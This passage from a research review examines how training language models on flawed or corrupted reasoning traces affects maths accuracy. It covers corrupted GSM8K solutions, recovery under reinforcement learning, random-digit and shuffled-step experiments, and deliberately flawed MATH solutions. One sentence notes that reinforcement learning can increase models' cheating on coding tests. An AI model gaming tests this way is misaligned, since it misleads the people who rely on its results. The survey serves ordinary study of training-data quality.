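In the hallucination example, the program changes the 6 to an 8 and recomputes the first equation as 8 × 2 = 16. It then replaces the old result, 12, wherever it appears later, so the second equation becomes 16 × 3/2 = 24 and the final answer changes to 24. The surrounding words stay the same. To make a flawed but successful version, the researchers put the original answer back. The model then trains on a solution whose equations give 24 students in the class but whose final answer is 18.

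This resembles the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found in real solutions. The experiment leaves out most of the other flaws on their list. Some of the calculation errors also look unrealistic, even though the program draws their sizes from a distribution fitted to real errors. For example, few models would write that 10.41722 students have brown eyes.

For each training set, the researchers chose one of the six error types and put the error in either the first or the last equation. They also chose one of three combinations: wrong trace and right answer, right trace and wrong answer, or both wrong. With ten doses, this gives 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 360 corrupted sets, plus one clean set, for a total of 361.

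### Accuracy after fine-tuning alone

The model fine-tuned on clean solutions solved 43.61% of the 1,319 test problems within two attempts. Average accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted solutions rose, to 13.80% when every solution was corrupted.

That fall probably overstates the harm from flawed but successful traces, because the average pools all three combinations. At each dose, 24 of the 36 models had trained on corrupted examples with wrong answers, which an outcome filter would have removed. Misra and colleagues report that right traces with wrong answers did the most harm, followed by examples with both wrong, and that wrong traces with right answers did the least. They plot the separate results in an appendix graph but don't give the values.

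Flawed but successful traces did the least harm, so the 12 models trained on nothing else must have averaged at least the pooled average of 13.8%. They cannot have averaged more than 41.4%, because the pooled average would then exceed 13.8% even if the other 24 models had scored zero. The loss compared with clean training could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 30 points, and some of it may come from having fewer clean solutions.

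One of the 360 models scored 43.57 points below the one trained on clean data, which means it got almost nothing right. The researchers do not say which model it was, but every answer in its training data was probably wrong. A model that has learned to always end with a wrong number will fail nearly every problem, even if the rest of its reasoning is good.

Errors in the first equation hurt more than errors in the last. An early error can spoil every later step, so a four-step solution could have four bad steps instead of the one caused by an error in the last equation.

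Accuracy fell with all six error types, but most slowly with hallucinations. This may be because an invented number leaves the operations and arithmetic correct and gives the model no consistent wrong rule to copy. Operator errors, by contrast, always swap multiplication with division and addition with subtraction, a rule the model could learn.

### How much the answer line matters

The ranking of the three combinations suggests that the final answer in a training example affects accuracy more than the steps before it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a similar imbalance in models that read a finished solution. Garcia altered the steps, the answer line or both in complete solutions to GSM8K problems, then gave each model a problem with its altered solution and asked for the answer.

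| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The smaller model answered only 6% of problems correctly from the question alone, so most of the 95% must have come from the answer line. In another test, Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution. This lowered the model's accuracy by 76 points when that part included the answer line, and by 4 points when the line had already been removed.

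Larger models rely on the answer line much less. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time.

Garcia tested models on the altered solutions but did not train any on them, so the results show how a model uses text it is given and leave open what it would learn by imitating that text. The steps also matter much more when a model writes its own solution. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after its first step and asked for an answer, the model gave fewer than 4% of the correct answers it would have reached by finishing.

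The most harmful combination of steps and answers also differs between reading solutions and training on them. Garcia found that when a model read a solution with a wrong answer line, correct steps raised its accuracy from 2% to 40%. Misra and colleagues found that training on correct steps with wrong answers did more harm than training on examples with both wrong. A model reading a solution can rely on its correct steps, whereas a model trained to imitate many such solutions may learn to ignore its own correct steps when it writes the answer.

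### Recovery through reinforcement learning

Misra and colleagues then trained all 361 models with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the full set of 7,473 clean problems, for 40,000 steps each with 8 attempts per step. The model that had started from clean solutions reached 60.71%. At every level of corruption, the average of the models that had started from corrupted solutions stayed within 0.5 points of that, and the worst of the 360 finished 1.83 points below it.

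This result covers flawed but successful traces even without a separate curve for them. If the worst model of any kind scored 58.9%, every model trained only on wrong traces with right answers scored at least that high.

A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model has to find the answers itself. During fine-tuning, the training data gave the correct answer, 18, after steps that led to 24. In reinforcement learning, a model whose steps lead to 24 will usually answer 24 and get no reward. Grade-school answers, unlike multiple-choice ones, are hard to guess, so correct steps are the most reliable way to get the reward. In coding tasks where a model can cheat the tests, however, reinforcement learning can increase the cheating instead of correcting it.

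OLMo-2-1B may also have known the material already. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists the GSM8K training problems among the data for a late stage of the OLMo 2 models' original training, in a collection of 10.7 billion tokens of mostly synthetic mathematics. The paper describes the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, but if the 1-billion-parameter model had the same data, it had seen correct solutions to these problems before it was fine-tuned on corrupted ones. In that case, reinforcement learning may have restored a skill that fine-tuning had only suppressed. Recovery could be much harder when a model first learns a subject from corrupted solutions.

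Across all the models, accuracy before reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with accuracy afterwards (between −0.06 and 0.00, depending on how many attempts the researchers allowed). This adds little to the recovery result, because nearly all the models ended up with about the same score, leaving hardly any difference to predict.

Larger models do not always show the same pattern. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) varied factors such as the number of examples and how often training repeated them, but did not introduce errors. Accuracy after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in Llama3-8B's accuracy after reinforcement learning, but the model that scored best after fine-tuning was usually not the best after reinforcement learning.

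### Eight wrong sums

Misra and colleagues wrote three-line fine-tuning examples, each with a question, one line of working and an answer. Some were correct, such as 26 + 760 = 786. Others combined random numbers, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and gave 26 as the answer. A model fine-tuned on eight of these wrong sums, then trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, scored 69.30%. The model fine-tuned on thousands of clean GSM8K solutions had scored 60.71%, and one trained with reinforcement learning alone scored only 35.00%.

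The researchers suggest this happens because fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to lay out a solution, while reinforcement learning teaches it how to solve the problem. Corrupted solutions still have the right layout, so they work as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Too much fine-tuning on detailed solutions may even hold a model back by narrowing the approaches it tries later. The researchers infer that developers who plan to use reinforcement learning may need to worry less about checking every step of synthetic solutions, provided the layout is intact and the reward depends on a reliable check of the outcome.

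Eight correct sums led to a score of 60.93%, eight points below the score for the eight wrong sums. This gap may well be chance, since the researchers report no repeat runs and there is no obvious reason why false arithmetic should help. The general advantage of short examples is more convincing, because nearly all the sets of 8 to 256 sums, right or wrong, beat all 361 sets of full solutions.

It is less clear whether the content of the short examples explains their advantage. With the reported settings, fine-tuning on 6,913 solutions takes about 6,900 updates, while fine-tuning on eight sums takes eight. Fine-tuning on just eight full GSM8K solutions would have shown whether the benefit came from simpler examples or less training, but the researchers did not try this.

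"Form" may also mean little more than answer formatting here, because the scoring program accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker, and the model without fine-tuning formatted its solutions badly. With 32 attempts instead of two, that model solved 80.1% of the problems, less than 10 percentage points behind the fine-tuned models. It seems to have lacked consistency more than the ability to reach the answer.

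*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) provides earlier support for the idea that correctness matters little at this stage. The models played Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, such as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. After reinforcement learning alone, Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30% accuracy and Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60%. Llama caught up when it was first fine-tuned on solutions that included checking the work and abandoning failing approaches, and it did equally well when all of those solutions were incorrect.

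But examples with no reasoning did not help. When Gandhi and colleagues left the traces empty or filled them with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at roughly 30% to 35%. So layout alone was not enough in Countdown, where the examples helped by showing a way to search for the answer.

Both sets of incorrect examples also had wrong final answers, so they support the explanation about form without directly testing flawed but successful traces.

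### Whether developers can stop checking the steps

Misra and colleagues tested one small model on one easy dataset, and recovery has been less complete elsewhere. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to reason about videos, using an existing set of reasoning traces that they considered low in quality. This lowered the model's scores on three benchmarks, and reinforcement learning did not make up the loss.

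| Training | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

The researchers blame the quality of the traces, but they did not compare these traces with better ones, so fine-tuning of any kind might have hurt this model.

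In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a step-level filter directly. They trained models to diagnose patients by ordering tests over several turns. One training set kept only runs that reached the correct diagnosis. The other selected individual turns by whether the model's leading diagnosis stayed on course and whether changes to that diagnosis were related to the tests the model had ordered.

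A 9-billion-parameter model reached 53% accuracy after fine-tuning with the step-level filter and 47% with the outcome filter. Most of that advantage remained after reinforcement learning, when the figures were 69% and 64%. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the final figures were 77% and 75%, a gap about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. The step-level filter also kept good turns from runs that never reached the right diagnosis, so the gain may not come only from removing bad steps.

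Allowing two attempts per problem is a smaller concern. A score of 60.71% with two attempts could correspond to anything from 37% to 61% with one, depending on how success is spread across the problems. But Misra and colleagues found the same recovery with one attempt, so the second attempt does not explain it.

A larger gap is that they did not check whether the recovered models' reasoning was valid. A model that had learned to write one result in its reasoning and give another as its answer might have stopped doing this, or might still do it sometimes on problems it could answer correctly anyway, and its accuracy would be the same either way.

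In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning steps of a 0.5-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The model had not trained on corrupted solutions. Among problems it could solve both before and after training, the share with at least one correct solution in which GPT-4o detected no errors rose to as much as 96%. This is weak evidence of valid reasoning, because GPT-4o judged only 57.8% of human-labelled examples correctly. Half of those examples contained no errors, so always answering "no error" would have scored 50%.

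Evidence also suggests that examples used before reinforcement learning can have a lasting effect on a model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues took eight logic and algorithm tasks on which reinforcement learning had left a model with vague reasoning that barely affected its answers. They first fine-tuned the model on a few good reasoning traces written by o3-mini, without showing it the final answers, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. When they used 64 traces, another model could settle on an answer from the trained model's reasoning alone about 65% of the time, compared with under 10% without fine-tuning. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces.

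That experiment compared good traces with none, so it does not show whether bad traces have an equally lasting effect. Researchers could test this by applying the same measures to the models that Misra and colleagues restored to 60% accuracy. They could also ask those models how confident they are, which the original study did not do.

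## Long reasoning traces with random digits and shuffled steps

Grade-school solutions take a few lines, but reasoning models write traces thousands of words long, in which they try an approach, check it, abandon it and try another. In *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) replaced digits in long traces with random ones to corrupt the content of individual steps. They also deleted, inserted or shuffled whole steps to disrupt how the steps fit together. The trained model tolerated random digits until every digit was random, but disordered steps removed most or all of the benefit of training.

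The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is a 32-billion-parameter model that normally writes short solutions. It learned from 4,618 traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, answered mathematics problems correctly. Each trace has a long "thought" section, where QwQ works on the problem, followed by a "solution" section that explains the answer step by step. Li and colleagues averaged the student's accuracy over four test sets: MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

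### Random digits

The middle column of this table was calculated, not measured. A random digit from 0 to 9 matches the original a tenth of the time, so some replacements change nothing.

| Digits replaced | Digits still correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66.3% |
| 20% | 82% | 64.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 64.2% |
| 70% | 37% | 62.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 2.7% |
| No fine-tuning | – | 56.7% |

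Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning is robust to errors in local content, which is a generous reading of the 70% result. Clean traces raised accuracy by only 9.6 points, and randomising 70% of the digits removed 4.3 of those points, nearly half the benefit. The 100% result appears in the first version of the paper, from February 2025, but not in the version published that November.

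The final answers in the random-digit samples were probably corrupted too, which matters because Garcia found that models can rely heavily on the answer line. Li and colleagues state that they left the solution section alone when they rearranged steps, but for digits they describe corrupting the "samples", with no such exception. The collapse to 2.7% accuracy also suggests that the answers were corrupted. If the solution sections had kept their correct numbers, the student would still have trained on 4,618 correct worked solutions and should have answered far more problems correctly.

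If the corruption also reached the answers, most of these training examples had a wrong answer as well as a wrong trace, and an outcome filter would discard them. With 50% of digits randomized, a three-digit answer has about a 17% chance of staying correct (0.55³), and with 70% the chance is 5%. The experiment shows how well a model can learn from noisy working, but it doesn't directly test flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

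### Why the collapse comes so late

When 70% of the digits are random, the correct digit still appears in its place 37% of the time, while each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely digit will write the correct one. When 100% are random, all ten digits are equally common, so frequency no longer distinguishes the correct one.

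This arithmetic explains why a collapse should come near 100%. The idea that the student learned this way is conjecture, but it clearly did not copy the noise at the rate it saw. If a solution depended on 50 digits and the student got each one wrong 18% of the time, the rate in the mildest condition, it would get all 50 right about once in 20,000 attempts. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) proves that a model's expected error on a many-step task is at most the sum of its errors on the individual steps, times a factor that does not depend on the number of steps. It also constructs a task where the errors do add up this way. A student that does well on long problems must therefore be making few errors per step, whatever its training data contained.

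Prior knowledge probably helped too. The student scored 84.8% on MATH-500 before any fine-tuning, so it could already calculate. It may have learned from the traces to write long, self-checking solutions while keeping its own arithmetic, until training on data with no correct signal overrode that arithmetic.

### Deleted, inserted and shuffled steps

For the other half of the experiment, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct divided each thought section into steps, starting a new one wherever there was backtracking, self-checking or a change of direction. Li and colleagues then deleted, shuffled or replaced 33%, 67% or 100% of the steps, taking the replacements from correct traces for other problems. They report the effects on accuracy mostly in words and a graph, but give exact figures for the length of the students' responses. On AIME 2024, the student trained on undamaged traces wrote 13,088 tokens on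 average.

| Change to steps | Tokens at 33% | Tokens at 67% | Tokens at 100% | Average accuracy as the dose rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11,889 | 6,798 | 620 | Falls steadily to the untrained model's level |
| Inserted from other problems | 12,858 | 12,864 | 5,304 | Falls to the untrained model's level and below |
| Shuffled | 13,451 | 16,221 | 18,054 | Falls sharply |

The student gained nothing from examples with every step deleted, which contained only the correct written-up solutions. Li and colleagues infer that the student needs to see how a solver handles errors and dead ends. In a related comparison, fine-tuning the same model on ordinary short solutions lowered its MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. Words that announce a change of direction seem to matter little, since average accuracy was still 63% after every sentence with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check"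 was removed.

After training on shuffled steps, the student began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The responses also referred to earlier calculations that did not exist. A model writes from beginning to end, so each step can use only results it has already written, but shuffled examples train it to write steps before the results they depend on.

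Reading disordered steps is much easier, because a model can search the whole trace for the relevant steps. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models finished mathematical traces with all natural language removed and the lines shuffled, and the models still found the right answer 83% of the time.

The students trained on inserted steps seem to have stopped adjusting the length of their output to the problem. The student trained on clean traces wrote an average of 3,551 tokens for a MATH problem and 13,088 for an AIME problem. With every step replaced, the averages for all four sets of problems fell between 5,137 and 5,407, which suggests that the student had learned to write a fixed amount of text before answering. Traces borrowed whole from other problems did much less harm in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025), although Puduppully and colleagues found that accuracy after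 such training drops sharply as problems need more operations.

These step experiments come closer than the digit experiment to flawed reasoning with a right answer, because they left the solution section correct. But that section also explains the answer soundly, so each example still contains a valid derivation after the damaged thoughts. The shuffled examples are also unrealistic because no real solver writes its steps in random order.

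### Does structure matter more than content?

Li and colleagues' results suggest that structure matters more than content, but the comparison is uneven. Digits make up a small part of a long trace, so replacing half of them leaves most of the text unchanged, while shuffling 67% of the steps moves most of the text. Inserting steps from other solutions damages content as well as structure, because it can put a step about counting combinations in a geometry solution.

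The harm from missing steps also depends on which model wrote the trace. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to the same 500,000 or so problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those with correct answers. They then deleted some steps at random and trained student models on what remained. Compared with training on the full traces, deleting steps made students of gpt-oss much worse but barely affected students of DeepSeek, which even improved on some benchmarks.

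Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models reason. DeepSeek-R1 often jumps to another idea without developing the last one, so many of its steps are redundant, whereas gpt-oss reasons more directly and each step matters. The student models learned these patterns. Even with intact traces, Llama3.1-8B averaged 29.5% after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 50.5% after training on gpt-oss's, though every solution in both sets had the right answer. Removing the most frequently branching DeepSeek traces raised average accuracy by up to 3.6 points. Examples of backtracking may be necessary, as Li, Cao and colleagues argue, but too many can evidently lower a student model's accuracy.

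### How much of the difference is noise

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The student trained with 50% random digits scored 3.3 points, or one problem, below the student trained on clean traces. It also beat the student trained with 20% random digits, and there is no plausible reason why more noise should help. Shuffling 67% of the steps lowered the score by 13.3 points, or four problems.

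The four-test average is only slightly steadier, because AIME's 30 problems count for as much as MATH's 500. One AIME problem moves the average by 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.3-point gap between the 20% and 50% doses.

Li and colleagues trained each model only once, so they cannot measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Their figures suggest the variation could be several points. They give the untrained model's average as 56.7% in this experiment and 54.2% elsewhere in the paper. They also trained on 17,000 QwQ traces by two methods, one updating the whole model and the other a small part of it. The resulting models scored 70% and 90% on AMC, but were within about a point of each other on the remaining mathematics tests. By contrast, Li, Xi and colleagues averaged their AIME scores over 32 runs of each trained model, which reduces the effect of chance in answering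 but not in training.

Differences of two or three points between the digit conditions therefore mean little. The collapse at 100% is far too large to be noise. Scores decline with all three kinds of step damage, which makes that pattern more believable than any single score.

### Errors that stay local and errors that spread

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) distinguished "static" noise, which they added after a trace was complete, from "dynamic" noise, which entered while a program was still computing the trace. In the bakery problem, a static error might give "6 × 8 = 43; 48 − 18 = 30", where the second step still uses the correct 48. A dynamic error would give "6 × 8 = 43; 43 − 18 = 25".

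Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters, was fine-tuned on 20,000 computer-generated traces for arithmetic or for finding the median of a list. The traces recorded each change in a program's variables as it solved the problem. For addition, the model scored 100% even when every example had 70% of its digits corrupted. With 90% corrupted, it learned nothing unless some examples were clean, in which case it again scored 100%. Models trained on answers alone were much more fragile. Their accuracy fell in proportion to the share of corrupted examples and reached zero when none were clean.

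Median finding was less robust. Accuracy held up with 25% random digits in every example, but often dropped to about half with more. The model could still pick out the middle number, but it failed on lists of even length, where it had to average the middle two. The first steps the model loses seem to be those the trace does not spell out, such as that division by two.

Errors that spread to later steps did more damage. When the program altered more than half of the values it created, the model failed every task. For medians, it could not reliably learn to divide by two when more than 30% were altered. Havrilla and Iyer hypothesize that a model can check a wrong step against several earlier ones, which works only if some of those are right. The way errors accumulate may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. If a calculation passes through ten values in turn and each has a 10% chance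 of corruption, the last is unaffected only 35% of the time, so a 10% rate of spreading errors makes far more than 10% of the trace wrong.

Havrilla and Iyer advise developers to filter out examples with large amounts of spreading error and to worry less about local errors. But every example in their fine-tuning tests of spreading errors contained such errors, so the tests do not show what share of these examples is tolerable in a dataset.

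Later work fits the distinction fairly well. Li, Cao and colleagues tested random digits in a model nearly 80 times larger, and accuracy again collapsed only when almost all the data was corrupt. Misra and colleagues used realistic errors and carried them forward through each solution, and accuracy fell steadily as the amount of corrupt data increased.

Of the tests Havrilla and Iyer ran, deleting lines comes closest to flawed reasoning with a right answer, because the answer stays. They class these deletions as static noise. Accuracy on addition fell furthest, to 60%, when they deleted 75% of the lines from every example, but it was 91% when they deleted every line. They suspect that partial deletion is worse because it leaves traces in so many different forms that the model cannot work out the full method.

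*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that learn to use websites. A student trained with full reasoning completed 41.5% of tasks in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, and one trained with no reasoning completed 33.6%. When the researchers cut each block of reasoning to 500 characters, about half its average length, and left the actions unchanged, the student completed 31.0%. At 250 characters, it completed 26.8%. Training on incomplete reasoning can therefore be worse than training on none.

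### Whether random digits resemble real mistakes

Random digits represent the errors in real solutions poorly because they have no pattern. Suppose that 60% of the training solutions that need 6 × 8 get it wrong. If the wrong results are random, 48 is by far the most common result and the model can learn it. If the wrong results are all 42, then 42 is more common than 48, and the model will learn that instead. A consistent mistake can displace the correct answer once it appears in more than half of the relevant cases, but random mistakes can do so only when almost no correct answers are left.

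Many of the flaws that get past an outcome filter are consistent in this way, such as the neglected preconditions and overgeneralizations on Mang and colleagues' list. A model could learn either as a habit. These flaws also look reasonable, whereas "1 + 1 = 3" contradicts the rest of the model's training data. The student's tolerance of 70% random digits is therefore weak evidence of how many plausible flaws it could handle.

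In one condition, Li, Cao and colleagues used genuine mistakes, training the student on about 4,600 QwQ traces that had reached wrong answers. That student averaged 63.1%, 3.2 points below the one trained on correct traces. This suggests real errors are not drastically worse than random digits, at least in a few thousand examples used to teach a capable model a new way of working. Li, Cao and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for distillation on a much larger scale. But a long trace can contain many sound steps before the one that makes its answer wrong, and the problems QwQ got wrong were probably harder than those it got right. An outcome filter would also have removed all of these traces.

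Li and colleagues selected the clean traces by checking their final answers and did not measure how many relied on flawed reasoning. The student that scored 66.3% had therefore probably already trained on an unknown number of flawed but successful traces.

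## Mixing fully flawed solutions into mathematics and code data

Chandra and colleagues had a model write solutions that were wrong from start to finish, rather than damaging correct ones with random digits or shuffled steps. They then mixed these solutions into a training set in increasing shares. Accuracy fell at every share they tried, including the lowest, 25%. But the flawed solutions also had wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. Other researchers have removed suspect solutions from existing datasets and report gains, but mostly without the controls needed to explain them.

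### From 0% to 100% flawed on MATH

Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on solutions written by Gemma-2-27B. For the good data, they sampled 64 solutions to each MATH training problem and randomly picked one with the right final answer. For the flawed data, they asked for a "completely flawed" solution in which every step used invented formulas and incorrect reasoning. If a flawed solution reached the right answer, they sampled again until they got a wrong one, so the flawed data contained no flawed but successful solutions.

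In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3. The flawed solution divides 24 by 32, multiplies by the square root of 24, multiplies by 4, divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26.

| Training data | Accuracy | Standard error | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% deliberately flawed | 23% | 1.9 | +11 |
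| 25% | 18% | 1.7 | +6 |
| 50% | 14% | 1.6 | +2 |
| 75% | 12% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 8% | 1.2 | −4 |
| Human-written solutions | 17% | 1.7 | +5 |

The standard errors follow from the 500 test problems: for accuracy *p*, the formula is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500).

### Whether 25% is tolerable

Chandra and colleagues conclude that models tolerate moderate error rates, because the model trained on data with 25% flawed solutions did about as well as the one trained on human-written solutions. Compared with clean model-written data, however, the same share of flawed solutions lowered the score from 23 points to 18, erasing nearly half of what the model had gained from training.

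Human-written solutions are also a weak baseline. Training on them gives a score of 17%, which the untrained model matches when its prompt includes four worked examples. The human solutions are correct, so something other than errors must be keeping the score low. A developer deciding whether to clean a model-written dataset needs to compare it with a cleaner version of the same dataset.

The scores for the 25% mix and the human-written data differ by one point, or five problems. The standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so the two are indistinguishable. The five-point drop from clean data is about twice its standard error. These standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because the models all answered the same problems. The overall fall from 23% to 8% is far too large to be due to chance.

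Each score is also the highest the model reached on the test problems at any point in training, which inflates all of them. Averaged over training, the model scored 19% with clean model-written data and 14% with human-written data, compared with maxima of 23% and 17%. Chandra and colleagues repeated those two conditions with five random seeds, and the maxima varied by only about half a percentage point, but they report no repeats for the mixes. The study also has no control trained only on the good solutions left in each mix, so some of the decline may come from having fewer good solutions.

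### Ordinary mistakes do much less harm

Gemma-2-27B also produced wrong solutions in ordinary attempts at the problems. Gemma-2-2B scored 19% after training on those solutions alone and 8% after training on the deliberately flawed ones. Both sets contain only wrong answers, so the 11-point gap must come mostly from the reasoning. On GSM8K, with only 594 training examples, ordinary wrong solutions did as well as correct ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 40% with the wrong solutions and 38% with the correct ones, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 59% and 58%.

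A likely reason is that ordinary wrong solutions are mostly sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong solutions and found only minor flaws in six. One was for a problem about four bags holding 24 kilos of sugar in total. Gemma correctly calculates that the torn bag has 3 kilos left, but then gives the other three bags 3 kilos each instead of 6. A student model that imitates this solution still learns how to set up the problem.

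Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found the same thing with more data. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems and trained separate models on the 22,222 solutions with right answers and the 25,778 with wrong ones. The models trained on wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right ones. They also improved on the training problems themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on those problems rose from 13% to 35% after training on wrong solutions to them, and to 36% after training on right ones, so it had not simply memorised the wrong answers.

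Yu, Liang and colleagues also added wrong solutions without removing right ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 512 right solutions scored 20.4%, and adding five times as many wrong ones raised its score to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew. Every model made 15 passes through its data, so adding the wrong solutions also gave the model six times as much training, which could account for some of the gain. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, likewise report that adding wrong-answer solutions helps on problems unlike those in training. They too point to the valid steps that many of these solutions contain.

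These results give reason to doubt that the 25% figure is a general limit. The lemonade solution is much worse than most of a model's genuine attempts at a problem.

### Code and Countdown

Chandra and colleagues also compared right and wrong solutions on MBPP, a collection of about 1,000 short Python programming problems, and Countdown, the number game described earlier. They did not vary the proportion of wrong solutions. All scores are percentages.

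| Model | MBPP, human-written | MBPP, wrong | MBPP, right | Countdown, wrong | Countdown, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 | 21 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 | 18 | 34 |

The wrong MBPP programs compiled but failed at least one test. All three models scored 2 to 6 points higher when trained on correct programs, but with 200 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The model was prompted to write only code, with no comments or explanations, so the examples contain no written reasoning, and the comparison is between working and broken programs.

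In Countdown, training on right solutions beat training on wrong ones by 16 to 20 points, which is well beyond chance with 1,000 test problems. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the need for an exact sequence of operations. The form of the answer probably matters too. To make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, one solution ends with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. This answer is itself a derivation, so an outcome filter that accepts it has checked the reasoning that matters, even if the model made mistakes before reaching it. An accepted answer to a MATH problem is often just a number, which a model can reach through flawed reasoning.

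### Closeness to the model's own writing

Chandra and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions from a model teach more than correct ones from people because model-written text is closer to what the student model would write itself, and therefore easier to learn from. They measure this closeness by the loss at the start of training, which is lower when the student already assigns the text a high probability. On MATH, the initial loss was 0.86 for human-written solutions and 0.55 to 0.59 for every model-written set.

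To test the idea, they had Gemma-2-27B rephrase the human solutions while keeping their logic. With the rephrased solutions, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with model-written solutions that had right answers. The rephrasing barely changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which fell from 3.996 to 3.873. In the one example they print, the rephrased solution ends with the answer line specified in their prompts, which the human original lacks, so some of the gain may come from formatting.

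As one baseline in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on raw debugger logs, which correctly record what a program does at each line. The model's average over seven benchmarks fell from 56.7% to 36.4%. Apparently, training on correct steps in an unfamiliar format can harm performance more than training on many errors.

However, closeness can't explain the decline on MATH. The fully flawed set had a starting loss of 0.59 and the clean set 0.57, yet the model trained on the flawed set scored 8% and the model trained on the clean set scored 23%. The quality of the reasoning still matters a great deal when solutions are equally familiar to the student.

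### The flaws already in the clean data

The "0%" condition contained some accidentally flawed solutions, though none were included deliberately. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with correct answers from each of two models, and judged four from Gemma-2-27B and two from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to be fundamentally flawed. With samples this small, the true rates could be anywhere from 12% to 74% for Gemma and from 3% to 56% for Qwen.

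Gemma's solutions made up the clean set, so the best score on MATH came from data in which perhaps 40% of the examples were flawed but successful. This is the most relevant result in the experiment but also the least controlled, because nobody trained the same model without those solutions. It's unknown whether the score would then have been 24% or 30% instead of 23%.

The solutions they print also show that an outcome filter can keep an invalid method and discard a correct one with a slip in it. In the course-selection problem described earlier, the accepted solution gets 9 by counting the same 3 programmes three times. Gemma's rejected solution divides the problem into the right cases: both mathematics courses, only Algebra, or only Geometry. In each of the last two cases, the student picks two of the three remaining subjects, which can be done in 3 ways. The solution counts 6 instead,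 so its total is 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 instead of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

In another pair, the problem asks for a long nested sum that starts 2002 + ½(2001 + ½(2000 + … and equals 4002. Both solutions use the same invalid subtraction to get 1001 + ½ × 2001 for half the sum. One correctly adds this up to 2001.5 and doubles it to get 4003, which is wrong. The other makes an additional mistake by adding it up to 2001, then doubles that to get the correct answer.

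### Removing solutions that mislead a smaller model

If flawed but successful solutions do harm, removing them should help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *EntroCoT* on two large collections of mathematics solutions, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath.

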